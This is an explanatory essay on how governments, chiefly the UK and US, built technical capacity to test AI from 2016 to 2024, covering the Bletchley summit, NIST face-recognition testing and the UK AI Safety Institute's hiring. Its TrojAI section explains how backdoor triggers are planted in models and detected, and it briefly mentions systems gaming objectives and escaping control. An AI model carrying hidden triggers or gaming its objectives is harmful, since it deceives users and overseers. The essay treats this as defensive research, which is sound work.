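# How governments built technical expertise in AI safety in 2023, what came before, and whether it changed policy

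## The claim about 2023 and how it can be tested

AI safety is the effort to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, whether people misuse it or a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Between 2016 and 2022, most governments that took an interest in AI wrote national strategies and statements of principle, and a few drafted laws. They largely left testing to the companies that built the systems. In 2023, some governments began to examine the most advanced systems for themselves. That summer the United Kingdom recruited a team of researchers to do this, and in November it and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a public body to test new systems. Other countries followed in 2024.

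Many observers thought these steps marked the point at which governments went from talking about advanced AI to understanding it. Their claim is partly that states gained staff who could test a system and tell whether its developer was right about it. Supporters of the claim also assume, often without saying so, that this expertise led to better policy. Hiring records and published test results can do much to show whether governments gained the expertise. It is much harder to establish whether policy improved, and a government can gain expertise without making better policy.

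### Basic terms

AI models, such as the GPT models behind the chatbot ChatGPT, are programs that developers train on large amounts of data. Training and running them takes a lot of processing power, known as compute. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the term covers different models from one year to the next.

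An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Testers might set a model a series of hacking problems and count how many it solves, or try to talk it out of refusing a dangerous request. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation by an outside body before the developer releases the model to the public. At that stage the developer can still delay the release or strengthen a safeguard. But nobody outside the company has the model yet, so the testers depend on the company for access. They often get it through a voluntary agreement, under which a developer gives a government access without being legally required to.

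A government has technical expertise when people on its payroll or under its direction can test a model themselves, for example by rerunning the developer's tests, and judge the developer's claims about it. Being able to summarise the developer's safety report is not enough. An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body where such people evaluate advanced models, usually without power to regulate. In its press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, of 2 November 2023, the UK government gave the British institute the task of testing new models before and after release. The tests were to cover risks from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI altogether, and the aim was to stop developers "marking their own homework".

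### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

OpenAI, an American company, launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had more than a million users within five days. GPT-4, a much stronger model, followed in mid-March 2023. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in the largest AI experiments. Elon Musk was among the signatories.

The warning that reached governments most directly came on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a single sentence saying that the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading developers, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer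 scientists. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. People signed as individuals and the sentence proposed no measures, so it bound no company or state. The Los Angeles Times article *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the question of whether the warning was a marketing ploy. That suspicion fits the chief executives, who had products to sell, better than it fits the signatories who were professors studying pandemics and nuclear technology.

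On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Two days later, officials from 28 countries met company executives and researchers at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. The summit produced two texts, which had different participants and different content but are often confused in later accounts.

The broader text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), appeared on 1 November. All 28 countries and the European Union agreed to it, including the United States and China, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The declaration identified particular risks at the frontier of AI, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The countries resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop policies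 in response, which could differ according to national circumstances. Their agenda included "relevant public sector capability", the closest the declaration came to promising that states would hire testers. It asked developers only to be transparent about their plans to measure and reduce harmful capabilities. It set no deadline, required no company to submit a model and assigned no one to check whether countries did what they had agreed to do. The United States and China probably would not have agreed to the same text if the wording had been stricter.

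A smaller group met on 2 November to discuss testing. The UK government published the outcome as *Safety Testing* (2023), which lists ten countries and the European Union, but not China. It also lists the companies Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Its substance went well beyond the declaration. The participants agreed that frontier models need rigorous assessment before and after release, and that governments have a growing role in seeing that outsiders carry out these assessments. Governments would invest in their own capacity to test and, where safe, share results with other countries in which the developer planned to deploy the model.

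In form the testing statement was weaker than its content suggests. It is a chair's summary of a meeting, which nobody signed, and its promises are all things that governments "plan" to do, in the case of investment "depending on their circumstances". The companies recognised the importance of collaborating on tests, but they did not undertake to hand over any particular model by any particular date. (The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support an international scientific report on frontier AI, which Bengio would lead, as a minister told the UK Parliament a week later.)

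### Who saw a turning point in 2023, and who did not

The British government made this claim about itself. When it announced the testing statement, it said that responsibility for determining the safety of frontier models was moving away from "sitting solely with the companies". It also said that in four months it had built the first team inside any G7 government able to evaluate the risks of such models. Ministers had an interest in saying so, but the claim about the team is specific enough to check.

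Outsiders also saw a change. Zoe Porter, a researcher at the University of York, wrote of "landmark times" in *Reflections on AI Governance in 2023* (2023). A year-end review on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site with many readers who work on AI risk, reported that policymakers were taking AI safety a lot more seriously (*2023: news on AI safety, animal welfare, global health, and more*). It cited a change of tone between two White House press briefings held two months apart, and a forum at which Senator Chuck Schumer asked the guests for their "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe. Both examples show politicians paying attention, but neither shows that anyone in government could test a model. The reviewer also worried about safety-washing, meaning initiatives that look like safety work but do little.

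The best-known dissent came from the annual "State of AI" report, compiled by the investor Nathan Benaich. According to *How the AI Landscape Has Shifted Over the Past Year* (Perrigo, 2023), the report found a "lack of concrete progress" towards regulating AI in 2023 and observed that developers were filling the gap by proposing their own regulatory models. It predicted little progress on global governance in 2024 beyond high-level voluntary commitments. The report came out in mid-October, before the American executive order, the Bletchley summit and the European Union's December deal on its AI Act, so it did not cover the year's busiest weeks. Its forecast holds up better as a criticism, because "high-level voluntary commitments" is a fair description of both Bletchley texts.

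Other critics accepted that something had happened but questioned its quality. TIME's *The 3 Most Important AI Policy Milestones of 2023* (2023) reported praise for the summit as a "major diplomatic achievement", but also complaints that it had left out civil society. Researchers had found that many of the safety policies companies published for the summit fell short of the best practices the UK government had set out beforehand. None of the companies, for instance, let safety testers check its models' training data. Porter argued that talk of malicious users and of AI escaping human control could distract from ordinary failures, such as a hospital system that gives a doctor a plausible but wrong recommendation. If she is right, a government could remain poor at judging the AI its own health service uses even after becoming very good at testing for rare disasters.

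### Attention, expertise, authority and effect

In his report, Benaich was looking for regulation, while British ministers were pointing to a team of testers. A state can have either without the other, so the two accounts contradict each other less directly than they seem to. Much of the argument about 2023 fails to separate four things that each need their own evidence.

Attention means speeches, summits, hearings and mentions in parliament. Expertise means people who can test a model. Authority means the legal power to obtain information from a developer or to make it act. Effect means a decision that changed because of a government's actions, such as a developer postponing a release or repairing a safeguard, or a ministry rewriting a rule after reading a test result.

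Attention may help a minister find the money for experts, but it can fade before anyone has been hired. Experts without authority see only what the developer chooses to show them. Sometimes officials have the legal power to demand technical documents but nobody on staff who can assess them. The AI Act, as negotiators agreed it in December 2023, gives enforcers a great deal of authority, with fines of up to 7% of a company's global revenue, but the size of the fines doesn't show whether enforcers can tell a good evaluation from a bad one.

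Effect is the hardest of the four to establish. A company that fixes a flaw after a government test might have found it anyway, and companies have little reason to announce that they ignored the results of a test.

### What counts of attention can and cannot show

Attention is the easiest of the four to count. The AI Index, a yearly statistical report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI), tracked for several years how often legislatures mentioned artificial intelligence. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) found that mentions across 81 countries had grown nearly 6.5 times since 2016, so the rise was well under way before ChatGPT became widely known. The *AI Index Report 2024* (2024) counted 1,247 mentions in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023, an increase of about three-quarters.

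The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) extended the series to 2024, with 1,889 mentions that year. After a change in method, it gave 1,557 for 2023, more than a quarter below the previous edition's figure for that year. Figures from different editions therefore cannot be combined in one trend line.

A more serious limit is that the count records each legislative session that mentions "artificial intelligence" as one mention, however long the discussion. A debate on catastrophic risk therefore counts the same as a passing remark about school software. Spain ranks first for 2016 to 2024, with 1,200 mentions against 710 for the United Kingdom, but this doesn't show that the Spanish state knew more about frontier models.

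The policymaking section of the latest edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), reports a different measure, the number of witnesses at hearings on AI in the US Congress. That number rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023 and was still 102 in 2025, a much sharper break than the parliamentary series shows. Industry's share of witnesses grew from 13% in the Congress of 2017–18 to 37% in the one that began in 2025, while government's share fell from 35% to 10%.

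Attention to AI has also spread to many more countries than the capacity to test it. By May 2026, *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (Inter-Parliamentary Union, 2025) had recorded inquiries, resolutions and similar steps in the parliaments of 68 countries. At the end of 2024, Stanford HAI listed ten countries, plus the European Union, that had launched or pledged a safety institute.

### The questions to ask of each government

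To get from attention to the other three, one has to look at particular institutions. The same six questions apply to all of them.

- Whom did the government hire, and how? People who have built or tested frontier models are scarce and private firms pay them well, so much depends on whether a state can bend its pay scales, borrow staff or recruit quickly.
- What model access and compute did these people have? Testing a product that any customer can buy is a different job from testing an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off.
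- How much money did they get, and did it arrive? In 2023 the British government promised its institute the use of a national computing network, the AI Research Resource. In August 2024 its successor cancelled £500 million of funding for that network.
- May they publish what they find? If results go only to the developer and to ministers, nobody else can judge the tests or learn from them.
- What legal power stands behind them? Under a voluntary agreement a developer can stop cooperating when a test becomes inconvenient, and the testers have no means of compelling it to continue.
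- What changed as a result? The best evidence is a specific decision that a developer or a government traces to a specific test. Praise counts for very little. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all welcomed the British institute on the day of its launch, when it had yet to set up the process by which it would test their next models.

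## What governments did about AI from 2016 to 2022

Many of the strategies and statements of principle from before 2023 were superficial, as people who describe that year as a turning point tend to say. But government scientists, mainly in the United States, were testing AI systems well before then, and some of their work was very good. They worked on face recognition and on models built for a single task, not on systems like GPT-4.

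### Plans and advisory bodies

Most governments started by publishing a plan or by asking a group of people for advice. These are the main examples.

| Body or plan | Who was behind it | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| US subcommittee on machine learning and AI, 2016 | Officials from 20 departments and agencies, plus White House offices | A report on AI policy |
| Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, 2017 | CIFAR, a research organisation, with federal money | C$125 million for researchers and three institutes |
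| House of Lords committee on AI, 2017–18 | Members of the UK's upper house, under Lord Clement-Jones | A report proposing an ethical code for AI |
| China's New Generation AI Development Plan, 2017 | The State Council, China's cabinet | Targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030 |
| UK Office for AI, from 2018 | Civil servants from two ministries | Coordination of AI policy, including the 2021 strategy |
| UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, from 2018 | Government staff with an outside board | Reviews, including one on biased algorithms |
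| EU High-Level Expert Group, 2018–19 | 52 people from companies, universities and civil society | Ethics guidelines and policy advice |
| US National Security Commission on AI, 2018–21 | 15 commissioners under Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google | A final report of more than 700 pages |
| OECD AI Principles, 2019 | Governments, with advice from an expert group | Non-binding principles, adopted by 42 countries |
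| UK AI Council, from 2019 | Leaders from industry, universities and the public sector | A "roadmap" of 16 recommendations |

None of these bodies had the job of testing AI models. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation probably came closest when it commissioned the company Faculty to work on ways to reduce bias in decision-making software. In 2019 the European group tested a checklist of questions that companies and other organisations answered about their own systems.

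Several of the groups did include people who understood the technology. The American commission's members included senior figures from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but they served part-time and their employers sold AI. In their final report, in March 2021, the commissioners called the shortage of skilled people the government's most conspicuous weakness in AI. Canada's funding helped to keep some of the world's best researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, in the country, but they did research at universities and institutes, and the strategy didn't involve them in checking products for the government.

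China's 2017 plan was mainly about catching up in AI and then leading. ChinAI Archive's *The Plan* lists targets of 150 billion yuan in core AI industry output by 2020 and 400 billion by 2025, and of becoming the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The State Council also wanted China to be able to assess and control the security of AI systems by 2025. This was still only a goal in 2017, but it was unusually early for a government to set one of that kind.

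In Britain, advice on AI tended to lead to more advice. The AI Council, which met four times a year, published a roadmap in January 2021 that mainly asked the government to write a national strategy. A month later, ministers told the Lords, who had returned to the subject to warn against complacency, that the roadmap echoed their message (UK Government, *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). The government published the strategy in September. *Innovation and opportunity* (Kazim, Almeida and colleagues, 2021), an early academic review, said the strategy could be read "primarily as a 'signalling' document", but also described its publication as a step-change in national policy.

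The international texts had a similar weakness. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, asked for AI systems to be robust, secure and safe, but left each country to work out how to check that they were. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European group, complained in a 2019 newspaper article that it had watered down its list of AI uses that should be off limits, and he called the result "ethics washing". Still, the group's work fed into the European Commission's proposal for an AI Act in April 2021.

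### What officials made of long-term risk

Contrary to a common charge, governments had thought about very advanced AI before 2023. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), published by the White House in the last months of the Obama administration, discusses the possibility that machines will outstrip human intelligence and escape human control. Members of the subcommittee in the table wrote it after holding five public workshops and receiving 161 written responses. An official from the White House science office and a scientist from the government's standards agency co-chaired the subcommittee, and the CIA and the National Security Agency both had seats on it.

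The officials considered the danger and decided that it "should have little impact on current policy", partly because they believed, like most private-sector experts, that AI able to match people across the full range of mental tasks was at least decades away. They also argued that the right policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. They thought the best way to prepare for distant risks was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems and to pay for research on the rest.

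The second argument is more interesting because it doesn't depend on a forecast, though it does assume that skill gained on present systems will carry over to later ones. The work on face recognition and hidden triggers described below shows how far that was true.

MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) notes that the report also covered the open technical problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper from the same year about how AI systems can go wrong by accident, for instance by finding a way to score well without doing what their designers wanted. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that had worried about superintelligent machines for years, so it had little reason to praise officials who played down the danger. MIRI also reported an interview in which Obama said that he had told his national security team to worry more about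 near-term threats, but that it would be prudent to think about benchmarks that could show when general intelligence was approaching.

The White House OSTP report had likened the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) thought the first appearance of life on Earth was a better comparison. He suspected that the officials knew they were understating AI's impact and didn't want to alarm the public.

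The subcommittee asked researchers how a government would recognise that general AI was getting closer. One sign they suggested was "transfer learning", where a model trained for one task can apply what it has learned to others. The report's example was a model trained to translate English into Spanish that could then write poetry in Russian. The officials recommended that their subcommittee watch for such milestones and report on them to senior members of the administration, and that industry keep the government informed. They also warned that monitoring would become harder if competition made companies more secretive.

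In June 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a single model that could translate, answer questions and write verse without separate training for each. It came close to the milestone that officials had proposed watching for in 2016, but no G7 government set up a team to test models of this kind until 2023.

Five years later, the UK Government went further in its statements. Its *National AI Strategy* (2021) said that it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. Artificial general intelligence is AI as capable as people at almost any mental task, and "non-aligned" means that its goals conflict with ours. The statement was remarkable for a government document in 2021, and most of the strategy is about economic growth. The Office for AI was to coordinate work on assessing long-term safety, including an evaluation of the government's technical expertise. Within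 six months, the government would set up a function to scan the horizon for AI safety issues. It would also work with defence and security bodies and leading researchers on how to prevent catastrophic risks. The strategy's pages on safety gave no budget or staff numbers for this work, so the promise about expertise is hard to judge except by who was in post later.

### The expert office that Congress closed

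The US Congress had once had its own staff to advise it on technology. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, after years of complaints that members had to rely on experts from the executive branch. One congressman said in the debate that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, and helped shape laws on subjects from energy to health care.

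The Office of Technology Assessment closed on 29 September 1995, with a full-time staff of 143 (Office of Technology Assessment, 1996). Its budget was only $22 million a year, but the new Republican majority wanted to make government smaller. COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reports that the Senate voted 54 to 45 against an attempt to save the office. Critics also said that its reports took too long to be useful to people who had to vote, that some were biased, and above all that other agencies already did the same work.

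Congress later asked one of those agencies, its auditor the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to fill the gap. GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, and in 2019 it created a science and technology office that it planned to expand from 49 analysts to 140. The figure of 750 includes many shorter papers, so the two totals aren't directly comparable, but the replacement was clearly much smaller for most of that time.

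The closure of Congress's technology assessment office probably only partly explains the lack of AI expertise a quarter of a century later. The office assessed technology for legislators, and even if it had survived, somebody would still have had to decide to hire people who could test a model. Executive agencies kept their own laboratories, and other countries also lacked AI expertise without having closed such an office. Congress did lose its own source of advice on whether those agencies and the companies were right. It never repealed the law that established the office, but it stopped funding it.

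### Testing face recognition

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. By the end of 2019, it had spent about 20 years testing face-recognition algorithms that developers submitted voluntarily, according to the Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*.

A face-recognition algorithm turns each photograph into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. If the score is above a threshold, the software treats the two photographs as showing the same person. The software can go wrong by matching two different people (a false positive) or by failing to match two pictures of one person (a false negative). Which mistake matters more depends on the use. A false negative may mean you have to try again to unlock your phone, while a false positive in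 a police search can put an innocent person on a list of suspects.

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, measured whether face recognition errors fall more heavily on some groups than on others. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from government files of mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than 3, while false positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On good-quality application photographs, false positive rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Some algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which fits the idea that the training photographs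 matter, though the researchers didn't test causes.

The staff could judge other people's claims as well as run tests, which is technical expertise in the full sense. For example, Grother and colleagues pointed out that much of the public argument about biased face recognition rested on two studies of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph, which is a different task. They also explained that many academic studies had concealed differences between groups by adjusting the threshold to hold the false positive rate constant, whereas a real system normally uses one fixed threshold for everybody.

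NIST published the results for each algorithm in more than 1,200 pages of charts, so buyers could compare products and critics could check the conclusions. The trade association used the same data to argue that the most accurate products showed no detectable differences between groups. However, the tests covered only the algorithms that developers had submitted, not the finished products that customers would use, as NIST explained when it released the study.

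### Hunting for hidden triggers

In 2019 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI. The project looked for ways to detect "trojans", which are instructions that a saboteur hides in an AI model and that take effect only when a particular trigger appears.

*Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a trojan. Someone adds to a model's training data a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labelled as a speed limit sign. The finished model reads ordinary stop signs correctly and passes normal tests, but anyone who sticks a yellow square on a real stop sign can make the model misread it. Organisations that download other people's models cannot easily tell whether someone has done this.

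NIST and its partners tested the proposed defences. They built sets of models, some clean and some with planted triggers, and kept part of the collection secret. Research teams then submitted programs meant to tell the two apart. The testers ran each program on the secret models and published its score on a leaderboard open to outsiders. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists rounds that began with image classifiers in 2020 and moved on in March 2021 to models that judge whether text is positive or negative, and later to models that answer questions.

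So American government staff were building and probing small language models, each with a narrow job, before ChatGPT existed. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), says that work on large language models could begin only after Meta released its LLaMA models to researchers in February 2023. LLaMA was among the first large models whose "weights", the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves, were available to researchers. The programme's round on large language models followed in April 2024.

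The teams made progress, and much of what they learned was how hard the problem is. Some looked for statistical oddities in the weights, which was quick but worked badly on large models. Others worked backwards to find an input that would set off the trigger, which took far more computing but was arguably the most successful method in the competition. Techniques developed for images often failed on language, and nobody found a reliable way to remove a trojan once it was discovered. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security crisis, because there are far too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be as subtle as an idea or the course of a conversation.

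### Why the skills did not carry over

TrojAI and the face-recognition tests give some support to the officials who thought in 2016 that work on existing problems would build capacity for later ones. NIST learned how to keep test data secret, run outsiders' software safely and publish results that rivals would accept, which are useful skills for testing any kind of AI. But the agency was still far from able to examine a frontier language model, partly because of the models themselves and partly because of how governments hired and spent money.

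A face-matching algorithm is easier to test than a language model because it does one thing and the files show who is in each photograph. A language model will respond to almost any request. Before testing whether it could help someone make a weapon, testers have to decide what dangerous help would look like, and they need a biologist or a chemist to tell whether the answer would work.

Access had also become more difficult. Companies wanted NIST to test their face recognition because ranking well helped them sell it. The developers of the largest language models had no comparable reason to give governments access. OpenAI let customers use GPT-3 over the internet but did not release its weights, and when it introduced GPT-4, it did not disclose the model's size or training data. American officials had worried about such secrecy in 2016.

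Pay was another obstacle. In 2018 the New York Times reported, citing tax filings, that OpenAI had paid its chief scientist more than $1.9 million in 2016, when it was still purely a non-profit. Most American federal employees on the standard pay scale could not earn a tenth of that. Governments were also short of compute. The TrojAI testers could train small models, but training a rival to GPT-3 was beyond any ordinary government laboratory's budget, and even running a very large model needs specialised equipment. In its 2021 strategy, the UK government promised only to review how much compute the country needed, and said the purpose was to support innovation.

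These obstacles don't fully explain the delay. Anybody with a GPT-3 account could have done modest testing, and academics did. Pay also proved less of a barrier than it had seemed once a prime minister took an interest. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the British team that became the AI Safety Institute, reported that within 11 weeks it had recruited researchers with more than 50 years of combined experience. Public warnings in the spring of 2023 had made many researchers unusually keen to help, but the speed of hiring still suggests that a lack of will had held earlier governments back at least as much as a lack of means.

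### How superficial was it?

Calling government work on AI in this period "superficial" is unfair to NIST, to the people who ran TrojAI, and to lawmakers who were working on AI before ChatGPT. By the end of 2022, the EU was negotiating its AI Act, China had issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, and NIST was about to publish a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Nobody can blame officials in 2016 for not examining large language models, which did not yet exist. GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, appeared in February 2019 and GPT-3 in June 2020, so governments had at most three to four years in which they could have built teams to test such models but didn't.

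In its September 2021 AI strategy, the British government told the Office for AI to evaluate technical expertise in government. By June 2023 that office belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had about 1,500 civil servants. When the investor Ian Hogarth arrived there that month as chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce, he found one frontier AI researcher on the staff, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years of experience in the field and had paused his doctorate to join in April.

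Hogarth had some interest in making the starting point look low, since it made his own recruiting look better. His count covers only one department and one speciality, so it leaves out the intelligence agency GCHQ and its National Cyber Security Centre, which had already led international work on protecting the data that AI systems learn from. People in secret work may also have known more than the public record shows. But the department he counted was responsible for AI policy, in a country that had included the risk of non-aligned general AI in an official strategy. Until that spring, it had no such specialist to ask whether a developer's claims about its newest model were true.

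The United States started from a better position, though not on frontier models. NIST had experience in testing and many companies trusted it, but it was only beginning its work on large language models. Eric Schmidt, whose commission had warned Congress two years earlier about the shortage of skilled people, said in May 2023 that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". That was an exaggeration if applied to the whole government. At the start of 2023, governments were giving AI plenty of attention and a few agencies could measure particular systems very well, but hardly anyone working for a government could have examined GPT-4 before its release.

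## The United Kingdom: recruiting AI researchers into government, 2023 and 2024

Ministers originally set up the British team that later tested frontier models because they wanted the country to have its own AI capabilities and to use the technology widely. On 24 April 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce ("foundation model" means much the same as general-purpose model). According to the government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the taskforce would spend the money on infrastructure for such models and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers also talked about safety, mainly as a way to give businesses and the public enough confidence to adopt AI.

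By 2 November the same team had become an institute for safety research and testing, and was no longer responsible for finding uses for AI in public services.

### A chair with access to the prime minister

Ministers named Ian Hogarth as chair of the AI Foundation Model Taskforce on 18 June 2023. He had co-written the "State of AI" report since 2018, and in April had warned in the Financial Times about a race to build "God-like AI". Ministers made safety research a key focus for the months before the Bletchley summit in their announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth would report directly to Sunak and the technology secretary, with the same "agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid vaccines.

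Hogarth had less formal freedom than this suggests. The Frontier AI Taskforce explained in September that its spending was subject to the same Treasury controls as the rest of the department's. The department's most senior civil servant was responsible for the accounts, and ministers answered for the taskforce in Parliament. But Hogarth had the prime minister's backing. Sunak released Ollie Ilott, who ran his domestic private office, to become the taskforce's director. Ilott had also led the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team, so he knew how to get things done in government, whose language Hogarth said he was still learning.

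Hogarth was an investor, and his appointment created a conflict of interest because he owned shares in some of the companies that the taskforce might have to examine. On 12 September, he told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that he had gone through every investment with Sarah Munby, the department's top official, and agreed to sell those that fell within the taskforce's scope (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). The job was unpaid, and he called the sales "reasonably expensive". Baroness Stowell, the committee's chair, suggested that the department publish the details. Hogarth welcomed the idea but said there was a reason to wait until the sales were complete.

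The taskforce had become the Frontier AI Taskforce five days before that hearing. The new name fitted its work on the most capable models, but a minister still described the £100 million, in a statement to Parliament after the change, as money to help the country adopt safe AI.

### What "years of experience" measured

Hogarth published four progress reports between September 2023 and May 2024, written in the style of the updates start-ups send to investors. For most of that time, he judged his recruiting by the team's combined years of frontier AI experience.

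| Date | Combined frontier experience | Technical researchers | Outside partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 years | 1 | None |
| September 2023 | Over 50 years | 10 | At least 4 |
| October 2023 | 150 years | Not given | 11 |
| February 2024 | 168 years | 23 or 24 | Over 20 |
| May 2024 | Not given | Over 30 | Not given |

Counting total years of frontier experience is defensible, since a department with a single specialist needed experienced people more than beginners. But the progress reports don't define frontier experience, list the people included, or show whether part-time staff counted in full. The last omission matters because Yarin Gal, the first research director, kept his post as an associate professor at Oxford. Five people with ten years each also produce the same total as 25 people with two years each. Expertise in biology or hacking adds nothing to the total, even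 though testers need it to judge whether a model is dangerous. The total also rises without new hires, because 24 researchers who stay for a year add 24 years.

The figure of 10 researchers comes from the Lords hearing, where Hogarth had to say how many people the "50 years" of experience covered. They averaged about five years each, compared with three for the one researcher he had found in June.

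Seven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce announced that it had "tripled the capacity" of its research team. This matches the rise in the researchers' combined experience from 50 years to 150, but the number of researchers probably grew more slowly. If it had tripled, the taskforce would have had about 30 in October, more than the 24 the department counted the following February, as reported by the technology news site UKTN (2024).

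The February figures also leave unclear how many of the researchers were new. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, wrote that the institute had "onboarded 23 technical researchers". The AI Security Institute's one-line summary of the same document, *Third progress report*, describes them as new since October. The department's count of 24 suggests that they were nearly the whole team. Combined experience had risen by only 18 years since November, so 23 newcomers would have added less than a year each unless departing staff took a lot of experience with them. Two senior recruits did leave in that period: David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who had helped to plan the research, and Rumman Chowdhury, whom the taskforce had hired in October to work on social harms.

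By May 2024, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) did not state their total experience, although Hogarth had called this measure "our core KPI" (key performance indicator) three months earlier. The team was large for a government to have built in a year, but well short of both the tenfold growth Hogarth had planned in September 2023 and his later target of 50 to 60 people by the end of 2024.

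The backgrounds of the senior recruits are better evidence of expertise than the totals. Jade Leung came from OpenAI, where she had led work on the governance of very advanced AI, and became the institute's chief technology officer in May 2024. Geoffrey Irving had worked at Google Brain and OpenAI before leading a safety team at Google DeepMind. He is best known for "debate", a proposal to supervise AI systems that are more capable than people by having two of them argue in front of a human judge. In July 2023, someone Hogarth was trying to recruit had doubted that the government would ever get a person like Irving. Irving joined as a research director in February 2024, alongside Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience.

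### Paying more than the civil service normally does

Hogarth told the peers that private companies were offering his candidates ten times as much to stay. In his October report he wrote, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." *Jade Leung* (Perrigo, 2024) reported that Leung took a big pay cut to leave OpenAI.

The institute still paid very well by civil service standards. It kept the base salary close to the normal scale and added an allowance that could be larger than the salary. An AI Safety Institute advert from 2024 offered £105,000 to £135,000, of which £54,710 was base salary. Another advert from that year covered a wider range of seniority, with total pay starting at £85,000.

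The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a job page online in 2026, puts most technical offers between £65,000 and £145,000. The institute places the job outside the government's usual pay framework for digital specialists because of the knowledge it requires. Someone at the highest level receives a base salary of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base, so it is worth about £21,600 a year. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, an advert from before the institute changed its name in February 2025, has the same £145,000 ceiling, so the maximum had not risen by 2026.

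The limit on individual pay was more of a constraint than the total budget. Baroness Harding, who sat on the Lords committee and had run England's Covid testing programme, said that £100 million "does buy you quite a lot of" AI researchers. If all 30 people on the technical team in May 2024 had earned £145,000, their pay would have totalled about £4.4 million a year, before pensions and other costs.

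### Hiring without open competition

Jobs in the British civil service normally go to the best candidate in a fair and open competition, but the law allows exceptions. Both of the 2024 adverts carried the label "not fair and open", which means the institute could fill the jobs under an exception, in this case for 12 to 24 months, on a temporary contract, a loan or a secondment.

The Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, describes how the institute got this freedom in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The institute approached the commission in 2024 because the people it wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying. The two bodies then tried out "class approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people without an open competition if the job was of an agreed type and the candidates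 had passed several technical and behavioural interviews. The commission monitored how the institute used the approvals, increased the number of exceptions the department could make, and later offered the arrangement to other organisations. It also publishes a list of the more senior appointments made this way.

This was a real change to the rules, and other parts of government could copy it. But the Civil Service Commission was praising its own scheme, and it didn't say how many people the institute hired under it or how long that took. The scheme also dates from 2024, so it cannot explain the speed of the first hires in 2023. Exceptions also let managers hire without advertising widely, so they may end up choosing people they or their colleagues already know. Managers can use technical interviews to check that such a person is competent, but not to find people who never heard about the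 job.

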